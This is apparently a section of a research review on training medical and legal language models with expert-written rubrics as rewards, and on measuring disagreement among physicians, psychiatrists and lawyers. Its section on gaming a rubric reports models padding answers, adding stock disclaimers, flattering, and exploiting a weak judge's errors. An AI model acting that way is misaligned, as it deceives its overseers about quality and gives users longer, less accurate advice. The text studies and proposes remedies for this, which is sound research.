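The training experiments in this section used the original HealthBench, so their results are only weak evidence of how well the same methods would prepare a model for HealthBench Professional, the harder 2026 test described earlier.

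### ClinAlign's rubrics and principles

Lyu and colleagues built the most fully documented set of rubrics that physicians have revised for training. They used GPT-5.1 to select 7,034 medical questions from 103,575 in public preference datasets. Three physicians compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided which was preferred.

GPT-5.1 drafted the rubric from the question, both answers and that choice. In the two-physician review described earlier, the first physician marked wrong or unclear criteria and pointed out anything missing, and the second audited the changes. GPT-5.1 then put the approved version into a standard format.

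Many of the physicians' edits made the same point about different questions. The researchers grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to turn them into 119 reusable principles, sorted by four features of the question:

- how urgent the problem is
- whether more information would settle it, and whether that requires an examination
- whether the user is a layperson or a professional
- which of 21 tasks the user wants help with, such as understanding a test result or planning care at home

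One principle covers cases that might be urgent but are missing key details. In these cases, the model should calmly explain the possible danger, give the next steps in order, and say when and where to seek care. The man with the swollen calf would be one such case.

For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies these features, retrieves the matching principles (22.9 on average) and turns them into 7 to 20 specific criteria. The researchers used this method to write rubrics for another 16,872 medical questions. At the pace recorded for the original set, physicians would have needed about 1,500 more hours to write these rubrics.

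The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model from their pilot, on each kind of rubric. The table also includes two parts of LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
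| Drafts edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Written from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The same method raised the score of a larger Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard. That was between OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) and the medical model Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), though all three models are now old.

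### What the physicians' edits added

On HealthBench Hard, the model gained 17.7 points with edited rubrics, of which the machine drafts account for 16.0 and the editing for 1.7. The editing added more on HealthBench as a whole (4.1 points) and on medical reasoning, where it accounted for the entire gain of 6.9 points.

The safety score, however, fell from 85.3 with the draft rubrics to 81.7 with the edited ones. Lyu and colleagues write that the physicians' edits made safety-critical behaviour such as triage more consistent, but this result doesn't support that claim. The published scores have no margins of error, so both the smaller gains and this drop could partly reflect chance. Still, developers can't assume that a doctor's edits make a rubric safer.

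The experiment also can't show how well a model would do without physicians' input. GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians had preferred when it wrote each draft, and by the earlier count, those choices made up about half of the physicians' judgements. The principles also came from rubrics that physicians had edited. To measure the physicians' full contribution, the researchers would have needed to train another model on drafts written with the original users' choices, or without any choices.

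Training on medical rubrics also raised the 4B model's score on a creative-writing test, from 13.2 to 50.5 with the drafts and to 61.3 with the largest set. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model got better at following instructions and organising its answers. If so, part of its gain on HealthBench may also come from these general skills and have little to do with medicine.

The evidence for collecting more questions is more consistent. With computing held constant, scores on HealthBench Hard rose as the number of questions increased from 1,000 to 20,000, even though the model saw each one fewer times. Most of the improvement came by 5,000 questions. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore get better value from a few physicians writing principles for many kinds of question than from many physicians refining one rubric at a time.

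The principles can also help without training. Lyu and colleagues let models turn the matching principles into a rubric while answering, then revise their drafts against it. Scores rose over the first few revisions and then levelled off.

### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues came closer to directly comparing physicians' rubrics with machine-written ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

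| How they trained the model | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A model judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A model judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training on machine-written rubrics based on reference answers worked as well as training on the physicians' own rubrics, even though the test used physicians' criteria, which should have favoured the physicians' rubrics. The reference answers supplied expert knowledge, though, and without them the score fell by 3.9 points. A doctor may therefore be able to contribute as much by writing one good answer for a model to break into criteria as by writing the criteria.

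Imitating expert answers gave the lowest score in the table, which fits the poor result of ClinAlign's pilot. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards one particular wording, whereas a rubric can reward an answer that makes the right points in different words.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving every question the same general criteria, such as "response is concise", but this worked less well because such criteria miss what a particular patient needs. The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This removes the need to set exact points, but leaves no record of which criteria the answer met.

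Alibaba's Quark team automated more of the work. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects answers from several leading models and keeps the points they share. When the answers differ too much, the system searches medical databases and clinical guidelines and writes a new reference answer. It then divides that answer into essential points, important points, useful extras and pitfalls.

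The researchers compared the resulting scores with people's choices between pairs of answers. When every type of criterion had the same weight, the answer people chose scored higher about twice as often as it scored lower. Doubling the weight of essential points and pitfalls raised the ratio to about three to one.

The ratio varied with the kind of fault. It was 4.74 to 1 when an answer seriously misunderstood the question and 3.3 to 1 when it left out a core topic. For medical risk it was only 1.25 to 1, or about 56% correct. When an answer contradicted itself, the rubric scores favoured the wrong answer twice as often as the right one. These rubrics detected omissions well but dangerous content poorly. Xu and colleagues combine them with other checks, including one that looks up individual claims in medical sources.

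### Making unsafe advice disqualifying

In ordinary rubric scoring, points for good sentences can offset the penalty for a dangerous one. An answer that includes the unchecked dose for the man with chest pain loses 4 points, which it could recover by meeting a few more criteria.

Geng and colleagues designed ProMedical's rubrics to prevent this trade. Each has weighted criteria for sound medical content, bonus criteria for qualities such as empathy, and safety criteria that act as a veto. When two answers are compared, the one with fewer safety violations wins regardless of everything else. For reinforcement learning, they combine the parts into one number:

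reward = (content + bonus, up to a limit of 1 + β) − λ × number of violations

They set λ to at least 1 + β. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, a perfect answer with one violation scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, while a plain, safe answer that meets half the content criteria scores 0.5. The chest-pain answer could not score well with the unchecked dose in it, however good the rest was.

A veto depends on the quality of the list of violations and of the judge that checks answers against it. ProMedical's reward model caught 86.8% of the violations in a test labelled by licensed physicians, and 91.5% of the answers it flagged contained one. If the judge misses a violation, the answer isn't penalized for it. A false alarm cancels the reward for good advice, so if false alarms are common on one subject, the model being trained may learn to say nothing useful about it.

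Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics. In each round, medical professionals corrected a sample of 500, and the researchers added the corrections to Gemini's instructions as examples for the next round. Eventually 96.4% passed the experts' review. This method needs little work from specialists because each correction can improve thousands of later rubrics.

According to the paper's abstract, the training raised overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7%. The same gaps appear in the results for judging answers, where Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 64.3% of the time and the reward model trained from it did so 86.6% of the time. The abstract's figures therefore seem to measure how well the reward model judges answers, not how good an assistant's advice is. Geng and colleagues also trained an assistant with this reward model, and it scored higher on HealthBench than one trained with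 the Rubrics as Rewards method.

### Rubrics from court judgments

A court judgment already contains much of what a legal rubric needs, because the judge sets out the issues in dispute and decides each one. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used this to build LEGIT, a set of rubrics from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments.

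A language model extracts the facts of each case and arranges the issues in a tree. In one case, a family claims on a life insurance policy. Whether the company must pay depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, unforeseen and externally caused. The model being tested is given the facts and the claim, and has to predict and explain the court's decision.

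A correct final decision earns 5 points. Raising the right issues earns up to 2 points and resolving them correctly earns up to 3, with the points divided equally among the issues. Suppose a case has four issues, and an answer raises three of them, resolves two correctly and predicts the wrong decision. It earns 2 × 3/4 + 3 × 2/4 = 3 points. An answer that guessed the decision correctly but discussed none of the issues would earn 5, even though the test is meant to measure legal reasoning.

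The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, with these scores as rewards. Its average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77 out of 10, close to the 4.82 of a much larger Gemma model. Rewarding only the final decision raised the average to 4.31. The model trained this way also got the final decision right less often than the one trained on the full rubric, so the points for reasoning seem to have helped the model reach the right result.

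But the trained model raised fewer of the relevant issues than before. The rubric doesn't directly reward leaving issues out, since a model still earns points for mentioning an issue it gets wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that a mistake on a small issue can lead the model to the wrong answer on a larger one, which loses more points than leaving the small issue out. The model learned to stick to straightforward issues. An omitted issue may be the one that would have won the client's case. By contrast, giving the model relevant statutes and precedents to read improved all three parts of the score.

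Judgments are a cheap source of expert reasoning, but they cover only part of a lawyer's work. LEGIT leaves out criminal cases and cases where the judge has discretion over the result, such as the amount awarded for pain and suffering. Courts mostly rule on the arguments the parties make, so a rubric based on a judgment may give no credit for a better argument that nobody raised. Judgments also come at the end of a dispute, but the tenant without heating needs to know what to do before there is a case.

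Experts can write criteria for that kind of advice directly. PRBench (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) is a large collection of expert rubrics for testing professional reasoning in fields including law and finance. Harvey's rubrics for Tenet, described earlier, are a rare public example of a developer using expert legal criteria as a reward.

### How models game a rubric

JudgmentBench found that lawyers' rubric scores matched the intended quality of legal documents less closely than their comparisons of the documents did. Training on rubric scores adds another problem, because it changes the model's answers in whatever way raises the score, including ways the rubric's author never considered.

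One way to score well on a rubric is to mention everything. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, using machine-written rubrics and a fairly reliable judge. Three leading models compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

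On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The answers were longer and made more factual claims, including more wrong ones.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. In HealthBench, the share of such points is lower but still 76.1%. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and no doctors took part in the comparison. The judges could share a dislike of long answers, but that alone would not explain why they also found more factual errors.

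Vague criteria are easier to game. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "well-organized", which appears in many rubrics. A model can satisfy it by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary says. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can also game safety criteria. If a rubric rewards advising people to consult a healthcare provider, the model can earn the points by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer. The man with chest pain would then get the same disclaimer as someone asking about vitamins.

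The training can also exploit a careless judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn points. Early in training, the panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these, and by the end 65%. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers:

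- The judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, such as "call an ambulance" when the criterion also required a warning not to drive.
- It gave credit for something the answer only implied.
- It accepted a related but different statement, such as "see a doctor soon" for "call emergency services now".

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test system that deliberately gives the judge such weaknesses, so that researchers can watch a model learn to exploit them during training. It lists flattery, padding and self-praise among the known tricks.

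Developers can also game a rubric themselves by training towards the test. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on physicians' rubrics and tested it on 1,000 questions it had never seen, but the training and test criteria both came from HealthBench. The model could therefore learn what HealthBench's criteria tend to reward, and the researchers acknowledge that testing on HealthBench exaggerated their gains. ClinAlign's results are somewhat more convincing in this respect, because its training questions came from elsewhere.

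### Remedies

A better judge reduces only the problems caused by the judge's own mistakes. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. The rest of the fall came from flaws that the rubrics didn't penalise.

Stopping training earlier also helps. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. When this probability stopped rising, the model had usually stopped improving.

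*Rubric Dropout* tackles this problem by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. All the answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. For a model with 8 billion parameters, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score on HealthBench Hard late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%, according to a stronger judge. The best score at any point hardly changed, at 31.5% compared with 31.2%, so the method mostly slowed the decline. Stopping training at the right moment would have worked as well, but finding that moment took regular checks by a judge that cost 20 times as much.

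Dropping criteria at random works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further. A developer using either method on medical rubrics might want to always keep the criteria about emergencies, since a training step without them could reward a well-written answer that doesn't mention calling an ambulance.

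Early on, Quark's developers found their model writing long, repetitive answers that collected points. They added a term that rewards useful medical phrases relative to the answer's length, so doubling the length without adding any more of them halves that part of the score. They also capped the points for extras, such as lifestyle tips, at twice the points for essentials, so an answer that misses every essential point gets nothing for extras.

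*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes checking as many criteria as possible with ordinary software, showing the judge only the material it needs for each remaining criterion, and handling critical violations separately. Software can check whether a legal memo names the filing deadline, but not whether the advice about the deadline is sound.

None of these methods adds a missing penalty, and models seem to be poor at writing penalties. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the machine-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's most serious mistakes often requires human intuition and specialist knowledge. ClinAlign gave its physicians little help with penalties, because its instructions asked GPT-5.1 for criteria in "positive, additive form", with nothing that deducted points.

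Doctors could do this work better after the model has had some training. A developer could show them the model's highest-scoring answers, without the rubric, and ask what is wrong with each one. For the man with chest pain, a doctor might find an answer that meets every criterion but doesn't mention an ambulance until the sixth paragraph, after a list of possible causes. The doctor could then add a penalty for delaying the emergency advice, and the developer could train the model again with the new criterion.

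## Measuring and handling disagreement among experts

Two doctors may read the same answer about chest pain and disagree over whether it delays the emergency advice long enough to deserve a penalty. The developer then has to decide which judgement the model should learn from. A second look will resolve the disagreement if one doctor missed a sentence, but not if they have different views about how cautious a chatbot should be.

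### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It can be high even when the raters have hardly read the answers. Suppose two doctors each mark 77% of criteria as met, and they agree on 77.5% of all the criteria. If they had marked at random in the same proportions, both would have marked a criterion as met 59.3% of the time (0.77 × 0.77) and as unmet 5.3% of the time (0.23 × 0.23), so they would have agreed on 64.6% by chance.

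Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two doctors, kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. The same figures imply that when one doctor marks a criterion as unmet, the other agrees only about half the time, which matters more to a developer looking for faults than the 77.5% overall agreement.

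Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would agree by chance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance on AI was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability but doesn't give the share of responses that clinicians found desirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share was half, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if it was 80%.

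Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same judgement, because chance agreement is then so high that a few differences pull kappa down sharply. If two lawyers each approve 95% of a model's summaries and agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91 for the same judgements.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes this problem in a test where two annotators scored a model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores 64 to 100% of the time, depending on the quality they were scoring. AC2, a version of Gwet's agreement measure for scales, never fell below 0.93. The paper calls kappa unstable on such data. The annotators agreed that most of the summaries were good, but because so few were poor, the test is weak evidence that they would agree on which to reject.

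For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

intraclass correlation = variance between answers / total variance

The rest comes from raters who are generally strict or lenient, and from disagreements over particular answers. Researchers commonly regard a value below 0.40 as poor.

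Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance. If one doctor gives every answer a 2 and another gives every answer a 4, their scores never match, whereas two scores picked at random from the whole set would match about half the time. The doctors disagree twice as much as they would by chance, so alpha is about −1.

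### Where HealthBench's physicians disagreed

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a model's answer met one of 34 criteria. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, so the two doctors above are roughly typical.

Borgohain and Mariathas then measured the sources of variation in these marks. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of it, which means few physicians were generally much stricter or more lenient than their colleagues. The criterion explained 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

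That remainder includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement, since one answer may meet a criterion that another fails. Based on the kappa of 0.36, roughly 36% of the variation consists of differences that two doctors would both see. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of that, which leaves about 20 points for differences between answers. The other 64% or so is disagreement about the same case, and very little of it comes from some doctors being more lenient overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

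Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations according to the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that doctors can agree that the evidence is uncertain, and therefore that a good answer should reflect that. But when a patient hasn't said whether he takes blood thinners, each doctor may assume something different.

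These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, but the practical effect could be larger than that suggests. If missing information caused the extra disagreement, supplying it would lower the disagreement rate in the cases that lacked it from 28.0% to 13.2%. The rate across all labelled cases would then fall from about 19% to 13%, which would still leave most of the disagreement.

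Disputed cases were also hard to predict. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a statistical model using features such as length and wording identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore can't easily tell from the text which answers need a second opinion.

No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

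### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between individual raters. Three psychiatrists scored 360 answers to invented messages about mental health, without knowing which of four models had written each one. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and comparing practice scores, they worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

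| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All eight factors fell well short of 0.40. Disagreement was greatest on answers that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was lowest for ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.137 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed about routine subjects as well as emergencies.

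Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and found that each had a different idea of what makes an answer good. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly forgiving of answers that passed that test. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Rater C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually has no information about. The average scores they gave were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

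The sharpest dispute was over disclaimers. Rater C gave high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 92% of the answers a 2. Rater A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

The average of those two scores is 3, a mediocre mark that matches neither psychiatrist's opinion. Its effect on training depends on how A feels about explicit reminders, which the scores don't show. If A doesn't mind them, an answer that includes one will have a higher average, and reinforcement learning will teach the model C's rule. If A dislikes them as much as C wants them, the two preferences will cancel out, and the model will learn nothing about whether to include them.

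Adding raters would make the average more stable without solving this. The reliability of an average of k raters is:

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.269 across all the factors together, so the average rating of nine similar psychiatrists would reach 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability. For disclaimers, it would take 32 psychiatrists. The resulting average would be precise, but it would still be a midpoint between incompatible standards.

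Some of the low reliability may come from the answers rather than the raters. The intraclass correlation falls when answers are about equally good, because there is little real difference to detect. Rater C's scores on the two harm scales averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to separate one answer from another. The paper also interprets these scales inconsistently, describing 5 as the best score on every factor but later treating C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 meant safest, C was strict about disclaimers and relaxed about harm, which is harder to explain by a single outlook.

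Three raters can show that such differences exist, but not how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found that they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, though the article gives no exact figures.

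### Why the two studies found different things

Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual physicians differed very little in leniency, while Jafari and colleagues found a gap of 1.7 points on a five-point scale between two psychiatrists' average scores for disclaimers. Much of the contrast comes from what the experts had to judge. A HealthBench criterion states what the answer should contain, and the physician only checks whether it does. The two psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI. They disagreed about whether it needed to, which they had to decide for themselves when scoring.

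The 2.4% also measures only general leniency. It misses a physician who is strict about disclaimers but lenient about empathy, because that physician's average is ordinary. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion. That is roughly 8% of the variation, more than three times as much as general leniency. The remainder still includes physicians' reactions to particular answers.

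The rating format also affects how much disagreement is recorded. A five-point scale can record the difference between a strict doctor and a lenient one on every answer, but on a yes-or-no criterion both give the same mark to any answer that is clearly good or clearly bad. Each expert also has more influence on a smaller panel. In one study, one unusual psychiatrist supplied a third of the scores, while a single physician among 186 has little influence.

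Mental health is a harder subject than much of general medicine, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six psychologists and therapists rate 90 simulated conversations, many of them about suicide, with three raters for each. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

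All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and received feedback during the study, so they may share habits that outside clinicians don't have. The conversations also varied widely in quality, which makes agreement easier to detect. Even so, all three raters gave the same rating only 74.7% of the time. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

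Doctors also disagree over values, and HealthBench's label for medical ambiguity may not capture this. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. The physicians' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was only 0.244. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The researchers designed the cases to force a choice between values such as autonomy and avoiding harm, so the result doesn't show how often doctors disagree over values on ordinary questions.

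### Disagreement among lawyers

There is less evidence from law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) asked six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, to judge whether fictional AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Three of them read each of 120 excerpts from the systems' technical documents and scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

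Differences in leniency mattered much more in AIReg-Bench than in HealthBench. One annotator scored 0.917 points lower than the others on average, and another scored 0.600 points higher. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both annotators' scores because removing people after seeing the results can make a panel look more consistent than it is. The strict annotator may also have read the law more accurately than the others.

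Judges disagree too, even after hearing the same arguments and discussing the case. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights and found that about 7% of decisions on alleged violations were split. Votes were more evenly divided when the applicant was vulnerable, a category the court uses but the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't define. A developer can't reasonably expect lawyers to agree about cases that divide the court's own judges.

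### Removing avoidable disagreement

Disagreement that comes from missing information is the easiest kind to fix. Two housing lawyers may give opposite marks to an answer about withholding rent because each assumed the tenant lives in a different place. Adding the location to the question could settle the disagreement. But real tenants often leave it out, and a model trained only on complete questions won't learn to ask for it, so the developer should keep some incomplete questions.

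Clearer criteria can also reduce disagreement. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found that legal experts' agreement on correctness rose by 11% when software divided each answer into separate points for them to judge, compared with scoring whole answers. *LP-Eval* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.94 between two legal experts using a structured rubric to assess statements of legal principle. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), the developers of the form that Bentley and colleagues used think its narrower questions and fixed order helped people and model judges agree.

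Rewriting criteria has limits, however. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained no more than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. A narrow criterion can also hide a dispute. If a developer replaces "sets appropriate boundaries" with "reminds the user that it is an AI", raters will agree more often, but only because the developer has adopted Rater C's standard for everyone. The experts should openly decide which standard to use before anyone starts scoring.

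Published guidelines can provide a standard that doesn't depend on who is on the panel. They are most useful when experts disagree about an established fact, such as a drug's maximum dose. But they may lag behind new evidence, differ between countries or barely cover patients with several illnesses. Bentley and colleagues drew on suicide-prevention guidelines for their rubric, but no universal guideline covered what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal, so experts still had to decide that themselves.

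When experts disagree on a question that has a right answer, it is worth finding that answer instead of preserving their different opinions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a revision that changed about 27% of the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the new answers scored 71.4% on 887 test questions, compared with 62.6% for one trained on the original answers. The researchers marked both models against the new answers, which favoured the model trained on them, but the gap still shows how much a result can depend on the choice of labels.

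### Reducing several judgements to one

In adjudication, the experts discuss their disagreement or a senior colleague decides. Zhongjing used another medical expert when two annotators disagreed, and ClinAlign, where the physicians' kappa was 0.47, required two physicians to approve each rubric. Adjudication works well when someone has overlooked a fact, but it takes more expert time, and a confident senior doctor can persuade colleagues to abandon a correct answer. If the developer saves only the final decision, nobody can later tell that the experts disagreed.

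Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible view of good care. More discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. Their doubt seems justified for the dispute about whether every answer needs a disclaimer. It is less certain for other factors, since the researchers didn't ask the psychiatrists to discuss their final scores and score again.

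Majority voting is cheaper but needs at least three raters. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases had only two physician raters, so most disagreements were ties. A majority label also looks the same whether the vote was 3 to 0 or 2 to 1. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, a quarter of the ratings were decided by a 2 to 1 vote. If the outvoted clinician has noticed a real danger, the majority label leaves out the most important judgement in the data. A developer could arrange another review of any answer that even one clinician considers harmful, but this would mean checking more false alarms.

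When experts give scores, using the median instead of the average can change the label substantially. Three annotators in AIReg-Bench gave one excerpt about a credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3.67, which suggests doubtful compliance, although no annotator chose a middling score. The median, which Marino and colleagues used as their reference, is 5 and does not reflect the view of the annotator who thought the system almost certainly broke the law. Asking that annotator to explain the low score is better than relying on either number.

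Correcting for a rater's leniency or strictness is less drastic than dropping the rater. If one lawyer's scores are usually 0.9 points below everyone else's, the developer can add 0.9 to each of them. This preserves the lawyer's ranking of the answers but assumes that the usual level of strictness is the right one. It wouldn't have settled the argument over disclaimers, because C gave nearly every answer the same score and so ranked almost none of them above the others.

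### Keeping the spread of opinion

A developer can instead keep every judgement and record how opinion was divided. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) did this in MENTAT, a set of psychiatric questions described in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, but only for triage and documentation, where several answers can be reasonable. The questions about diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer, and the psychiatrists who wrote them settled disputes by debate.

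Eight experts rated the five possible answers to each of these questions from 0 to 100, providing 657 sets of ratings for 57 questions. Lamparth and colleagues turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model with two extra numbers for each expert:

P(A preferred to B by this expert) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + s × (rA − rB))))

The slope s is larger for experts who separate good options more sharply from bad ones. The offset g accounts for other habits in how each expert uses the scale. The option scores r, adjusted for these habits, determine each option's share of the experts' preference. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5 for three options would become 59%, 36% and 5%. One expert also identified options that were plainly wrong, and the researchers set those options' shares to zero to keep errors out of the labels while preserving disagreement.

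As a check, the researchers looked at where the question writer's preferred answer ranked. The adjusted model always placed it among the top three of the five options, but the ordinary model did not always do so. This supports the method only modestly, since the writer's opinion is just one more expert judgement. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the shares could also serve as training labels, but they built MENTAT for evaluation and didn't train a model on it.

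Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020 that is far weaker than current systems, on judges' votes from the European Court of Human Rights. If five of seven judges found a violation, the label was 71% instead of a plain yes. The model's predictions moved only slightly closer to the judges' votes, and its score for identifying violations fell from 68.0 to 65.2 out of 100. On split decisions alone, the score fell from 53.7 to 46.2, although the test included only 112 of these and scores varied by several points between training runs.

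About 93% of the decisions were unanimous, so the new labels were usually identical to the old ones, and the model had few examples of real disagreement to learn from. The result is discouraging but doesn't rule the method out for data with more disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), which didn't use experts, found that the best way to predict the majority's choice was not the best way to predict how the annotators' choices were spread, so a developer has to test for both.

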